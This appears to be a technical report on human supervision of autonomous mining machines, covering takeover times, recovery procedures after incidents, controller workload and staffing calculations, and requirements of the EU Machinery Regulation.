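| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | 1.41 s faster |

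The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better supported, and Zhang and colleagues recommend banning such devices where a person could have to take over urgently. At 40 km/h, a truck travels another 15 m while its supervisor puts down a tablet. Mounting the tablet on the desk would avoid most of that delay.

Because people take over faster with practice, many experiments overstate how quickly they would do so at work. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over nine times, and each request came within a minute of the car starting to drive itself. A supervisor who gets one request a week will respond at a speed closer to that of a participant's first attempt than their ninth.

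Reviews differ on how much alerts shorten takeover time. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* pooled 51 studies and found that alerts cut it by 64.7%. Zhang and colleagues found a reduction of 0.58 s, roughly a fifth of the average takeover time. Their figure comes from comparisons within experiments, so differences between experiments are less likely to distort it. Buyers shouldn't count on an alert to cut takeover time by two-thirds.

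### Estimating the slow responses

Zhang and colleagues warn that collisions depend on the slowest responses rather than the mean. They don't give percentiles, but their data allow a rough estimate. In the studies that reported both figures, the mean was 1.123 times the median. If takeover times follow a lognormal curve, that ratio fixes the spread:

σ = √(2 ln 1.123) ≈ 0.48

A mean of 2.72 s then gives a median of 2.4 s, a 95th percentile of 5.3 s and a 99th percentile of 7.4 s. Slow responses may well be slower in practice, because the studies' averages exclude people who never responded.

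In the earlier example of a truck at 40 km/h that detects an object at 60 m, a person has 2.1 s before the truck must begin to brake. Based on this curve, about six in ten people would be too late.

Drivers in real cars may respond faster than those in simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculate an average of 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. However, these drivers were testing cars for the manufacturers and were presumably watching the road. A supervisor with several machines and other work to do is more like the distracted simulator participants.

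Some automated cars request a takeover too late to help a driver who hasn't already noticed the problem. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. On average, one issued the request 0.56 s before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 s before.

### Regaining the controls before understanding the scene

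Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the person's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees. By then the person has the controls but may not know what is around the vehicle.

For *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 s. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked which were faster or slower than their own. Their placement of the cars stopped improving once clips were 7 to 12 s long, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 s.

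The table combines these results with the average takeover time and with timings of drivers' eye movements, hand movements and mirror checks from an earlier simulator experiment that Lu and colleagues cite.

| After the request | Time | Distance at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 s | 6 m |
| Hands reach the wheel | 1.5 s | 17 m |
| First deliberate steering or braking | 2.7 s | 30 m |
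| Mirror check | About 3 s | 33 m |
| Layout of the traffic is clear | 7 to 12 s | 78 to 133 m |
| Relative speeds are clear | 20 s or more | At least 222 m |

The times for understanding the scene are only a guide. Participants had no other task to put aside, so someone busy might need longer. But they had to remember up to six cars, and a driver who only needs to brake can act on much less information. Steering round an obstacle or pulling out in front of another truck requires fuller knowledge of the scene.

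A driver who takes over quickly may still be distracted. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a British simulator study in which 97 people each did eight drives. While the car drove itself, they read, did puzzles, used a phone, drank or pretended to eat popcorn. Some needed more than 10 s to take over, the limit in the rules for the first approved self-driving system. People using phones often took over sooner because they carried on with the phone while starting to drive. Few participants checked their mirrors.

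A site that judges supervisors only by takeover time would reward the phone users. It should also check whether they stopped the other task and can describe what is near the machine.

### Adding time to act

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and proposed setting the time budget by adding a buffer to the person's predicted takeover time. In car research, the budget normally runs until the car would reach the obstacle, so it includes the time needed to brake or steer. The time budgets calculated earlier for the haul truck do not include that time.

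Across the experiments that recommended a budget, takeover time averaged 2.65 s and the buffer averaged 6 s, for a total of 8.65 s. A truck at 40 km/h travels 96 m in that time. For the estimated 95th-percentile driver, the distance rises to about 126 m. With a detection range of only 60 m, the truck would have to travel at about 19 km/h or less to give that driver enough time.

These buffers come from car experiments, most of them at much higher speeds, so a mine would have to test its own. The time budget can also be too long. Liang and colleagues found that very early requests can seem like false alarms, and people may then ignore them.

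### Taking over from a control room

A person in a control room starts with less information than a driver in the vehicle, as Mutzenich (2022) notes in a doctoral thesis on remote operators. The remote operator also has a harder task than the sprayer supervisors described earlier, who only had to acknowledge a warning.

Remote driving also takes practice. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) found significantly more interventions among drivers with less than 200 km of experience, partly because they braked late at traffic signs. Harsh braking was one of the most frequent problems. A mine supervisor who drives each stopped truck 500 m to a parking area would need 400 recoveries to reach 200 km.

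*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) sets out a process, based on interviews with experts, that avoids most of the time pressure in a handover. The vehicle notifies the remote operator while it is carrying out a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The operator connects and assesses the situation, but takes over only once the vehicle has reached a safe state, usually a standstill. The operator then chooses whether to drive the vehicle or to assist while it drives itself, and the vehicle has to approve the choice.

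The vehicle has already stopped when the operator takes over, so the takeover is no longer urgent. The operator can spend 20 s working out what is happening without the vehicle getting any closer to the obstacle. A mine should also have its haul trucks stop before a handover wherever they can do so safely, rather than ask a distant supervisor to take over a moving truck.

### What happens when nobody answers

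Even with a long time budget, some people will not take over in time. On the curve estimated above, about 1 person in 70 would still not have taken over after 7 s, and about 1 in 600 after 10 s. If each truck in a fleet of 20 makes one request per 12-hour shift, supervisors will receive 14,600 requests a year. They would take longer than 7 s to answer about 200 of these, and longer than 10 s to answer about 24.

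Someone who has fallen asleep or left the desk may never answer a request to take control, and a supervisor whose radio link has failed never gets the request. Allowing more time doesn't help in these cases, so the machine needs a safe fallback that works without a person.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car whose driver may be asleep on a reclined seat. To hand over control, the car raises the seat, asks the driver to take over and announces that the automation will switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounds every 5 seconds and becomes continuous for the last 5 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car stops.

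A haul truck near an obstacle can't wait that long, so it should start slowing when it makes the request and begin a full stop at the last safe moment. On a slippery ramp, the fallback has to be the gentler manoeuvre described earlier.

The supervisor may respond to a handover request late, when the truck is already braking. If any movement of the controls cancelled the stop, a supervisor who knocked a joystick while reaching for the radio could send the truck towards the obstacle. The truck should therefore finish its stop unless the supervisor has deliberately acknowledged the handover and the path is clear.

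### Planned changes to manual control

People take much longer to resume control when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton observed 26 men and women in a simulated car at 70 mph, according to EE World. The car prompted them to take over at random intervals during normal motorway driving, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to do so. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that a few very slow responses stretched the range. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should publish the full spread of times.

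Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the median takeover takes 2.1 to 3.5 s longer without time pressure than with it. Much of the extra time may be useful, because Zhang and colleagues explain that drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before taking over.

Mine operators therefore have no reason to rush a planned handover. If the truck is parked in a marked bay, waiting for the slowest driver in the experiment delays it by only 26 s. A truck moving at 40 km/h would cover 286 m in that time.

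The request can also come in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* describes a simulator experiment in which cars approaching a motorway exit first informed drivers, then warned them and finally told them to take over. A control room could similarly tell a driver which truck is coming, report when it has parked and give permission to board only once it can't move.

### The check driver who switched to manual by accident

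In June 2014, a check driver was riding in an autonomous truck in Western Australia to calibrate it when the truck mounted the earth bank beside the haul road. No one was injured, and the mine suspended its autonomous fleet. According to the incident summary that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce, the check driver appeared to have accidentally switched the truck to manual 15 seconds before it mounted the bank.

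Fifteen seconds is more than five times the average takeover time. The check driver was already in the cab and could see the road, so a longer time budget would have made little difference. The driver probably didn't know there was anything to take over.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues classify this as a mode error, in which someone acts as if a machine were in one mode when it is in another. They point out the same risk in a drill rig operated with a wireless Xbox controller, whose buttons and sticks do different things depending on whether the rig is drilling, setting up or driving. Some of the directions also seem inconsistent, because the operator pushes one way to raise the jacks and the opposite way to raise the mast.

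They suggest using sound to identify the mode, since an operator can hear it while looking elsewhere. In the truck, a spoken "manual control" at the moment of the switch might have been enough. Requiring two separate actions to leave autonomous mode would also make an accidental switch less likely.

The truck could also check that someone is driving it, and begin stopping if it detects no steering or pedal input within 2 s of switching to manual. With the delay and braking rate from the worked example, a truck travelling at 40 km/h on a dry road would come to rest after about 59 m. It would travel 167 m in 15 s at that speed. The summary doesn't give the truck's actual speed, but the check would have left a wide margin at any normal speed.

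### The recovered truck that others could not see

The October 2018 collision described earlier happened during a recovery. The stopped truck had left a single lane on the ramp for other autonomous trucks to pass. The worker drove the stopped truck into that lane before its site awareness system had finished starting up and begun to broadcast its position.

The driver couldn't see the other truck coming from behind. It was following a lane that was clear as long as the first truck stayed parked.

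Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that all the components worked as intended. The start-up delay was normal for the system, and each step in the recovery was reasonable on its own. But nothing made the driver wait until the truck was visible to the others.

The summary doesn't give the length of the delay. If it was 30 s, a truck at 40 km/h could have covered 333 m before the control system registered the parked truck as active. A driver can't tell whether the system has done so by looking up the road. A working display may also be misleading, because a vehicle that receives other vehicles' positions may not be sending its own.

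The best remedy is to keep the parking brake locked until the control system confirms that it is receiving the truck's position. Without that confirmation, the truck stays where it is and the mine loses some production. A written rule to wait would be cheaper, but a worker would have to remember it while a truck is blocking the ramp.

### The two trucks that moved as people boarded

In the December 2019 boarding incident described at the start, the two operators believed that the stopped trucks had lost communication and couldn't move. WorkSafe WA later established that the trucks had stopped for a different reason.

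The failed communications trailer had cut several vehicles near the trucks off from the network. The control system projected a "safety bubble" to keep the autonomous trucks away from those vehicles. The two trucks could still communicate but had stopped because of the bubble. They were in exception mode, in which a truck applies its brakes until the problem clears.

Someone then gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area. As the operators were about to board, the last vehicle that had lost contact was deactivated, which removed the bubble that had been keeping the trucks stopped. The trucks returned to autonomous mode and resumed their last command. Each sounded its horn twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, while the other stepped out of the second truck's path.

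Burgess-Limerick and colleagues again conclude that the systems worked as designed. The trailer was an exception because it had failed, but the trucks responded to that failure as intended. They stopped while the bubble was there, and once it had gone they sounded the horn before moving. The design became dangerous because the people on the ground didn't know what was holding the trucks still.

The first public account, a short incident summary, also gave the mistaken explanation that the two trucks had lost communication. Only the regulator's later report corrected it.

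Status lights on the trucks showed their mode, but the operators didn't notice them. The lights showed only the current mode, so an operator who saw that a truck was in exception mode still wouldn't have known whether it would stay in that mode for two seconds or an hour. WorkSafe WA distinguishes a truck in exception mode, which is unsafe to approach, from a suspended truck.

Checking each component for faults would not have revealed this risk. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommend additional methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between parts that may all be working. An analyst can use it to ask when an ordinary command would be dangerous. For example, deactivating a vehicle is harmless when nobody is near a truck but could kill someone on a truck's ladder.

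### A procedure for taking control

The two recovery incidents suggest an order of steps for any machine that someone has to board:

1. **Confirm the mode.** The supervisor reads the machine's mode and the reason for its stop from the control system. The person on the ground checks the status lights from a safe distance. If the two don't agree, or the mode isn't one that the site has defined as safe to approach, nobody goes closer.
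2. **Isolate the machine.** The supervisor suspends it, and the person who will board adds a hold that only they can release. The hold has to work whatever happens to other vehicles or the network.
3. **Confirm that its position is visible to others.** The control room and at least one nearby vehicle report where their screens show the machine. Until they do, it stays isolated and other traffic stays away.
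4. **Transfer control.** The driver switches the stationary machine to manual. Whoever had control keeps responsibility for it until the driver acknowledges.
5. **Acknowledge.** The driver states the machine's number, its mode and the nearest traffic, and the supervisor repeats them. The driver then releases the hold and moves off.

The hold should keep the truck from moving but leave its position broadcast on. Otherwise, the truck would be safe to board but would disappear from other vehicles' screens, and the driver would have to release the hold before anyone could confirm the truck's position.

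People also need to apply a hold before they are close enough for the truck to hit them. They could first use a handheld stop button like Caterpillar's, then maintain the hold with a lockable switch at ground level. If two people are working on the truck, each needs their own lock so that one can't release the hold while the other is still on the ladder.

In the boarding incident, the first step would have shown that the trucks were in exception mode. If the operators had missed that, the isolation would have kept the trucks still when the bubble disappeared. Confirming the position would have delayed the driver on the ramp until the passing truck could respond. The check driver's truck was moving, so most of these steps could not have applied, but an acknowledgement would have exposed the accidental switch.

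A spoken acknowledgement is harder to give by accident than a touch on the wheel. In the Department for Transport study, participants at one of the two laboratories had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control. At the other, they took control by using the wheel or pedals. The laboratories also differed in other ways, so the study can't show whether the spoken acknowledgement made takeovers safer. Asking the driver to name the nearest traffic is a stricter check, because a driver who is ready to drive may not have looked at the traffic.

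Recovering a stopped truck is safest when nobody boards it. After the 2019 incident, WorkSafe WA told mines to consider moving stopped trucks by remote control or in a "follow me" mode. This would remove the risk of a truck moving unexpectedly while someone is on its ladder, though the supervisor would still need to confirm the truck's mode and position and keep people away from it.

### Returning the machine to autonomous mode

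When the truck goes back to autonomous mode, it could start to move while the driver is climbing down, the reverse of the danger in the boarding incident. The driver should park, isolate the truck and only then select autonomous mode. The hold stays on until the driver has reached an agreed safe place and the supervisor has confirmed both positions.

Before accepting control, the control system should check that the truck is where the map shows it, that its sensors are working and that it has a new task. A person may have parked the truck outside its lane or tipped its load, so its earlier task may no longer make sense. The supervisor then acknowledges that the truck is under autonomous control and the driver releases the hold, followed by the restart checks and the horn.

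*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* describes several ways to return control from a remote operator to the vehicle. The operator can request it, the vehicle can offer it, or it can happen automatically. An automatic return saves work when the operator has only been assisting, but on a mixed site it could leave a supervisor thinking a truck is waiting for orders when it is about to drive off. The truck can offer to resume, but it should stay stopped until the supervisor accepts.

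## Staffing and supporting remote supervisors

When one supervisor looks after 25 trucks, a stopped truck may have to wait for a response. The number of machines per supervisor affects how long each stopped machine stands idle and limits which stopping decisions a site can safely leave to the supervisor.

### A queue for one supervisor

Suppose 25 machines each need help once an hour, and each request takes 2 minutes on average. The supervisor is then busy for 50 minutes of every hour, or 83% of the time. Ten spare minutes may sound like enough, but requests often come close together, and the supervisor can't use a quiet spell to deal with the next ones in advance. If ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy and s is the average time per request, a machine waits on average

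sρ/(1−ρ)

before the supervisor starts to help it. In the example, that is 10 minutes.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that the supervisor handles them one at a time, in order. It also assumes that many requests are quick and a few take much longer than average. If every request took exactly 2 minutes, the average wait would be 5 minutes.

Finally, the formula keeps the request rate constant, although a machine makes no new requests while it waits. The last column of the table corrects for this.

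| Machines | Time busy, constant request rate | Average wait, constant request rate | Average wait if stopped machines make no requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 min | 0.8 min |
| 15 | 50% | 2 min | 1.5 min |
| 20 | 67% | 4 min | 2.5 min |
| 25 | 83% | 10 min | 4.3 min |
| 28 | 93% | 28 min | 5.8 min |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | 7.2 min |

The corrected waits are shorter partly because idle trucks send no requests, and with 25 machines, more than two are idle at any given time. But real requests come in clusters, which makes the wait longer. If a network fault stops ten trucks at once, the last one waits 18 minutes even if the supervisor was free when the fault began.

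A truck parked in a safe place can wait 10 minutes for help and lose only some production. But a truck travelling at 40 km/h that detects something 60 m ahead leaves a person 2.1 s to respond, and five requests in six would reach a supervisor who was already busy. A much smaller fleet doesn't solve this. Even with only two machines, the supervisor would be helping the other one during about 3% of requests, whereas in the earlier example, asking a supervisor about a potentially fatal danger was worthwhile only if they failed in fewer than about 0.12% of real cases.

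A supervisor with a fleet this size can therefore make decisions that can wait, such as releasing a route or clearing a stopped truck to restart. They can close a wet ramp if reports of rain go to the front of the queue. They can also press an emergency stop if they happen to see danger, but the site shouldn't rely on them to do so.

### Sharing supervisors among vehicles

Several supervisors can share a fleet, with each request going to whoever is free. In the example, adding a second supervisor for the same 25 machines cuts the average wait from 10 minutes to 25 seconds. Even if the fleet also doubles to 50, the wait falls to 4.5 minutes, because one supervisor can keep helping machines while the other handles a long request.

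Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, analysed sharing for autonomous cars joining a highway that human drivers also use. A remote supervisor takes control if the joining car and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within a few seconds. The car can't queue at that moment, so if every supervisor is busy, it merges unsupervised. For k supervisors, the share of requests that find nobody free is

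(aᵏ/k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

where a is the request rate multiplied by the average handling time. For the 25 machines, a is 0.83. If their requests were as urgent as a merge, two supervisors would miss 16% of them, four would miss 0.9% and five would miss 0.15%. The mine would need six to get below 0.12%, and each would be busy only 14% of the time. Sharing helps larger fleets more. A mine with 100 trucks would need 11 supervisors in one pool, compared with 24 in four separate teams. These numbers count only requests that find nobody free, so slow and mistaken answers would come on top.

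Hickert and colleagues found that preventing requests can achieve more than adding supervisors. In their model, cooperating autonomous cars already on the highway speed up or slow down to make room. When 30% of vehicles were autonomous, cooperation raised the share of requests that the same team could cover from just over 90% to 99.9999%. A mine's control system could similarly hold one truck back before two routes conflict, so the supervisor never has to deal with the conflict.

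Coverage was generally worst when there were roughly equal numbers of autonomous and human-driven vehicles. A mine halfway through converting to autonomous vehicles may therefore need more supervisors than it will later.

These results come from calculations, not from a trial with real supervisors. They assume that arrivals are random, that handling times vary in the same way as in the simple queue, and that vehicles are spread evenly along a free-flowing, single-lane road. Haul trucks bunch up at excavators and dump points, so a mine can use the method but would need its own numbers.

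Hickert and colleagues also estimate that, without any of these improvements, one person could supervise merges for 18 vehicles on highways, or about 52 if the vehicles spend most of their time on other roads. Elsewhere they give the higher figure as 66. The estimate allows 60 s for each merge in an 18-minute trip and assumes the supervisor goes from one merge to the next without a gap. That supervisor would always be busy, and in the simple queue the wait would then grow without limit. The ratio is therefore an upper limit, and a site that staffed to it would leave many merges unsupervised.

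### What controllers say about the work

Mines call the people who supervise haul truck fleets controllers. One controller interviewed for Pascoe's *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020) said that a controller looked after 25 trucks on average, with the help of one "builder", who maintains the digital model of the mine. In a manned operation, the controller said, 40 drivers could think for themselves. The figure of 25 is one controller's estimate, and a mine shouldn't adopt it as a standard. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, who quote the interview, also found that one person supervised up to four semi-autonomous dozers and that one workstation controlled three drill rigs.

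*Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (Chirgwin, 2021) gives the fullest account of the job. Chirgwin observed seven control rooms at four Australian mining companies over six years and informally interviewed more than 100 people. She also worked for five months as a controller at a mine where she had earlier helped introduce the autonomous system.

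Controllers who had run both manned and autonomous fleets told Chirgwin that automation had increased their workload, mental effort and communication, although they had expected it to make their work easier. She found that they acted every few minutes, often on several things at once. This is close to the example's rate of one request every 2.4 minutes. Running manned and autonomous trucks together added to the workload because the two fleets needed different things from the controller.

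Much of the controllers' work had little to do with the trucks' safety. Chirgwin listed 232 control room tasks and found that controllers were responsible for 52 of them, three times as many as any other role. They also monitored systems such as tyre and fuel sensors, and wrote reports by hand although the fleet system already recorded the data. When controllers have little spare time, such chores delay their responses to the trucks. If reports take another 5 minutes an hour, split into tasks as long as the trucks' requests, the average wait rises from 10 to 22 minutes.

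People contact controllers by radio, by phone and in person. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that field workers can't tell whether the controller is already dealing with someone else, and may not realise how long the last request will take. Both sides can become frustrated, especially if the controller has little field experience and has never met the workers.

Chirgwin often saw controllers go up to 6 hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and some took none in a 12-hour shift. Several fell asleep at their desks, although the company provided sleep pods. Often nobody could relieve them, so a colleague had to cover both jobs. Suppose one controller in the example covers a colleague's 25 trucks as well as their own for half an hour. During that time, 25 requests arrive and the controller can handle only 15. Once the colleague returns, the two need about another hour to clear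 the backlog, which helps explain why people cut their breaks short.

Breaks seemed to improve when controllers moved to remote centres in the city, but many then drove for more than 30 minutes after a 12-hour shift. Of 50 controllers interviewed, 38 reported health problems, including migraines, sleep deprivation and urinary tract infections. Chirgwin had no comparison group and does not claim that the job caused these problems. She also didn't measure how workload affected accidents. Her observations are still good evidence that a mine can't assume its controllers are rested and free to respond.

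### Why people miss rare failures

Hiring more supervisors leaves each of them with too little to do. The six people needed to answer urgent requests from 25 trucks would each have nothing to handle for 86% of the shift, and people are poor at watching for rare events.

In the classic experiment, Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), participants spent two hours watching a pointer step round a blank dial and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. A controller who has watched a screen for 6 hours is far past the point at which the participants' attention began to fail.

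Reliable automation makes the problem worse for people who have other work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two simulated flying tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught 82% when the system's reliability varied during the session but only 33% when it stayed constant. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they did well. This suggests that the problem was how they divided their attention, as it was for the trainee who was attending to one dozer while another hit an excavator.

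People may also trust an automatic aid over the evidence in front of them, which researchers call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by giving some students an aid during a simulated flight. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it wrongly recommended an action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted it. A controller whose screen shows a clear road may discount a radio call from someone standing beside a truck. Trained controllers may do better than the students did, but a site should test that before relying on it.

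Skills can fade too, some faster than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Similarly, a controller may remember how to steer a truck remotely but struggle to work out why it stopped.

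A recent study of doctors suggests that such losses could appear within months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. Doctors working without AI found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

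Young (2024) calls the broader problem mental underload, which matters most where people act as a backstop for automation. His remedies include periodically returning some control to people, giving them secondary tasks related to the main one, and redesigning the work to avoid long quiet periods. The last two could suit a control room well. Unlike writing production reports, checking road reports against the map keeps a controller's attention on the mine.

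### What a controller cannot see

Even an alert controller can't tell from the control room whether a road is wet. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues explain that controllers rely on people in the pit to report road conditions before they can slow the trucks. Those people rely on the controller for information about the rest of the mine, so safety depends on each telling the other what they know in time.

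A report about a wet ramp can come too late. The grader driver has to notice the water, get through on a busy radio channel and say which ramp is wet. The controller then has to find the ramp on the map and restrict the speed. If this takes 5 minutes and a truck passes every 2 minutes, two or three trucks will have descended the ramp at full speed. Letting the grader driver impose a temporary speed limit would be quicker. The controller could then decide when to lift it, after someone has inspected the road.

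The controller can also wrongly assume that the control system's map matches the ground. The unmarked intersection in the 2014 water cart collision would have looked normal on the screen. A rule keeping each new road closed in the system until a field worker had photographed its signs would have revealed that the intersection was unmarked.

### Overrides and forgotten locks

When an autonomous truck can't finish a task, its human controller may have to act for it. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (Pascoe, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 employees at a Western Australian mine about the work left to people after automation. That work included building virtual mine models, calling trucks into the loading area and clearing objects that trucks had detected.

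Clearing an object is risky because the controller overrules a safeguard from far away. Suppose a controller clears 30 objects a shift and only one in 1,000 is a real danger. After a month of harmless rocks and tumbleweed, the controller would clear the next object out of habit. The remote tipping against a red light described earlier was a similar error.

Area locks, which keep autonomous trucks out of a work area, fail when field workers forget to set them. If crews lock areas 20 times a day and forget once in 1,000 times, trucks will be free to enter an occupied area about seven times a year. More training might halve that. A better design would lock the area automatically when a light vehicle enters and show the driver a clear confirmation. If no confirmation appeared, the driver would have to wait outside. The area would stay locked until everyone had left.

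Requiring a second person's approval may not prevent a bad override. The May 2024 collision on Rio Tinto's railway could be an example. According to *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024), an account by Australia's Mining and Energy Union (MEU), an autonomous train ran into the rear of a train that had broken in two, while six recovery workers were at the other end. The union believes train control meant to send the recovery locomotive an override letting it approach, but sent the override to the wrong train.

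The override was for trains with a driver on board, who would have had 30 seconds to respond before the brakes came on automatically. According to this account, the train that received it had no driver. The union says that a supervisor had to check and approve each override before a controller could issue it, and that Rio Tinto had recently introduced the override in response to an earlier collision.

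This remains an allegation. MQWorld quotes an early statement from the rail regulator, which said the recovery train had reportedly hit the train it had come to collect. Rio Tinto said nobody was nearby. By the union's timings, about 13 minutes passed between the mayday call and the collision, which should have been long enough to stop a train if someone had known which one to stop. The union doesn't explain why nobody did.

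Whatever happened in that case, a controller can send an override to the wrong machine. If this happens once in 1,000 overrides and an independent check catches nine errors in ten, one override in 10,000 reaches the wrong machine. A checker who looks at the same screen and usually just approves may catch only half the errors, which would make the rate one in 2,000. A system that blocked attended-train overrides to trains without a driver would prevent that particular error whenever it worked.

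WorkSafe WA found a related weakness in the 2019 incident in which two trucks moved as operators were boarding. Staff could override functions that designers had intended as critical safety controls, which WorkSafe WA listed as a contributory cause. A mine should therefore list every override that can release a stopped machine and remove those it doesn't need. For each remaining override, the system should show what is keeping the machine stopped and what will happen when the override releases it.

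### Choosing staff numbers, breaks and priorities

A mine can begin by logging every request for a few weeks, with its cause and how long it took to resolve. It should plan for the busiest hour, because controllers matter most during network faults and storms, which don't show up in an average shift. In the example, a limit of 15 trucks per controller keeps the average wait to 2 minutes and leaves half the controller's time for calls and checking the map. Fixing the causes of requests also shortens the wait. With 25 trucks per controller, halving the number of requests cuts the average wait from 10 minutes to about 1.4.

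New controllers should start with fewer machines. The dozer operators described by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues began with two and worked up to four. At the mines Chirgwin visited, experienced controllers from manned fleets often waited two or three months for training on the autonomous system. Companies also refused to release controllers for courses to avoid losing production. This saves little production if tired controllers leave, because the shortage increases the workload of those who remain.

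Mines need extra controllers to cover breaks. One relief controller can give seven colleagues half an hour off every four hours and still take a break, if handovers are quick. Mackworth's results suggest that four hours is too long to watch for rare events, so controllers should also switch between monitoring and other duties at least every half hour. If nobody can cover a break, the mine should park some of the trucks. This shows the people who set staffing levels the effect of having too few controllers.

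Displays should clearly show which machine needs help and why. They should also show when a road report or survey was last updated, because an old map looks just like a new one. Field workers need a simple signal that the controller is busy, with an estimate of the wait. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found screens mounted so high that controllers had to tilt their heads back, and systems that required excessive mouse use. Fixing these problems costs little compared with replacing a controller who leaves with a neck injury.

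Controllers need to practice handling the rare events they are there for. A simulator can present a truck sliding on a ramp, a wrong boundary or a sudden loss of communication without endangering anyone. The dozer system provides some practice because the operator drives the first pass of each job remotely and has to reconnect after 12 passes. Practice should include diagnosing the problem and deciding to do nothing, since a controller who has rehearsed only overrides may override too quickly.

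Controllers should handle urgent requests first instead of taking all requests in order of arrival. If one request in ten is urgent and can interrupt whatever the controller is doing, the average wait for urgent requests falls from 10 minutes to 11 seconds, while the others wait about 11 minutes. Eleven seconds is still too slow when a truck is about to hit someone, so the machine must already have stopped or be able to stop itself. Interruptions also cause mistakes in careful work such as editing the map, so a mine should allow them for only a few kinds of request.

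| Request | While the request waits | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone may be hurt or trapped near a machine | All machines nearby stay stopped | The controller, who drops other work |
| Rain or a slippery ramp | A field worker's temporary speed limit applies | The controller, next in line |
| A truck has stopped where it blocks other traffic | The control system holds approaching trucks | The controller, next in line |
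| A parked truck has detected an unidentified object | The truck stays where it is | The controller, in order of arrival |
| A visitor wants to enter the autonomous zone | The visitor waits at the gate | The builder or relief controller |
| The mine wants a production report | Nothing has to stop | The fleet system, automatically |

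## Judging the arrangement by law, standards and tests

Before a site transfers a stopping decision from its controllers to a machine, an assessor has to judge whether the machine can make it. The assessor may work for a regulator, an insurer or the site itself. The law sets minimum requirements, and standards set levels for how dependable the stop has to be, but only tests show how it performs on that site's roads.

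### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets requirements for autonomous mobile machines and specifies what their supervisors may do. A machine must perform its own safety functions even under remote orders, so if a supervisor tells a truck to drive on, it must still stop for a person in its path.

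The machine must also work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. It may need both, depending on the risk assessment. On a mixed site, people work inside the zone, so a fence alone can't protect them.

The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor may take these actions only while able to see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices are working. A controller who clears a detected object by looking at a map, without a camera view, would probably not meet the requirement to see the working area.

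Under the regulation, the machine must not be able to operate if its "supervisory function" is not active. The regulation defines this function as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives alerts and gives limited orders, so nobody has to watch all the time. It does not specify whether a live connection is enough or whether someone has to be at the desk. If a connection is enough, a truck could keep running while its controller slept in front of a working screen. An assessor can ask for a stricter arrangement, such as a system that prompts the controller every ten minutes and parks the fleet if nobody answers.

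Losing or regaining communication must not create a hazard, and the machine must not start unexpectedly. The reversing collision at Christmas Creek would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

The general requirements for stop controls, including emergency stops, do not apply to a mobile machine's travel. Separate rules cover how the machine slows, stops and stays still. A mine that wants field workers to be able to stop a moving truck should therefore write that into the contract.

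The regulation also helps investigators by requiring control systems to be able to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years. Machines whose behaviour evolves through learning must also keep data on their safety-related decisions for one year. However, these records are only for proving conformity when a national authority asks for them and gives its reasons, so a site that wants them after a near miss needs its own agreement with the manufacturer.

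### The start date, the 2026 amendment and missing guidance

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Older guides may give 14 January. According to IBF Solutions, a supplier of compliance software, that was the date in the original text before the EU corrected it. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the previous directive before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale.

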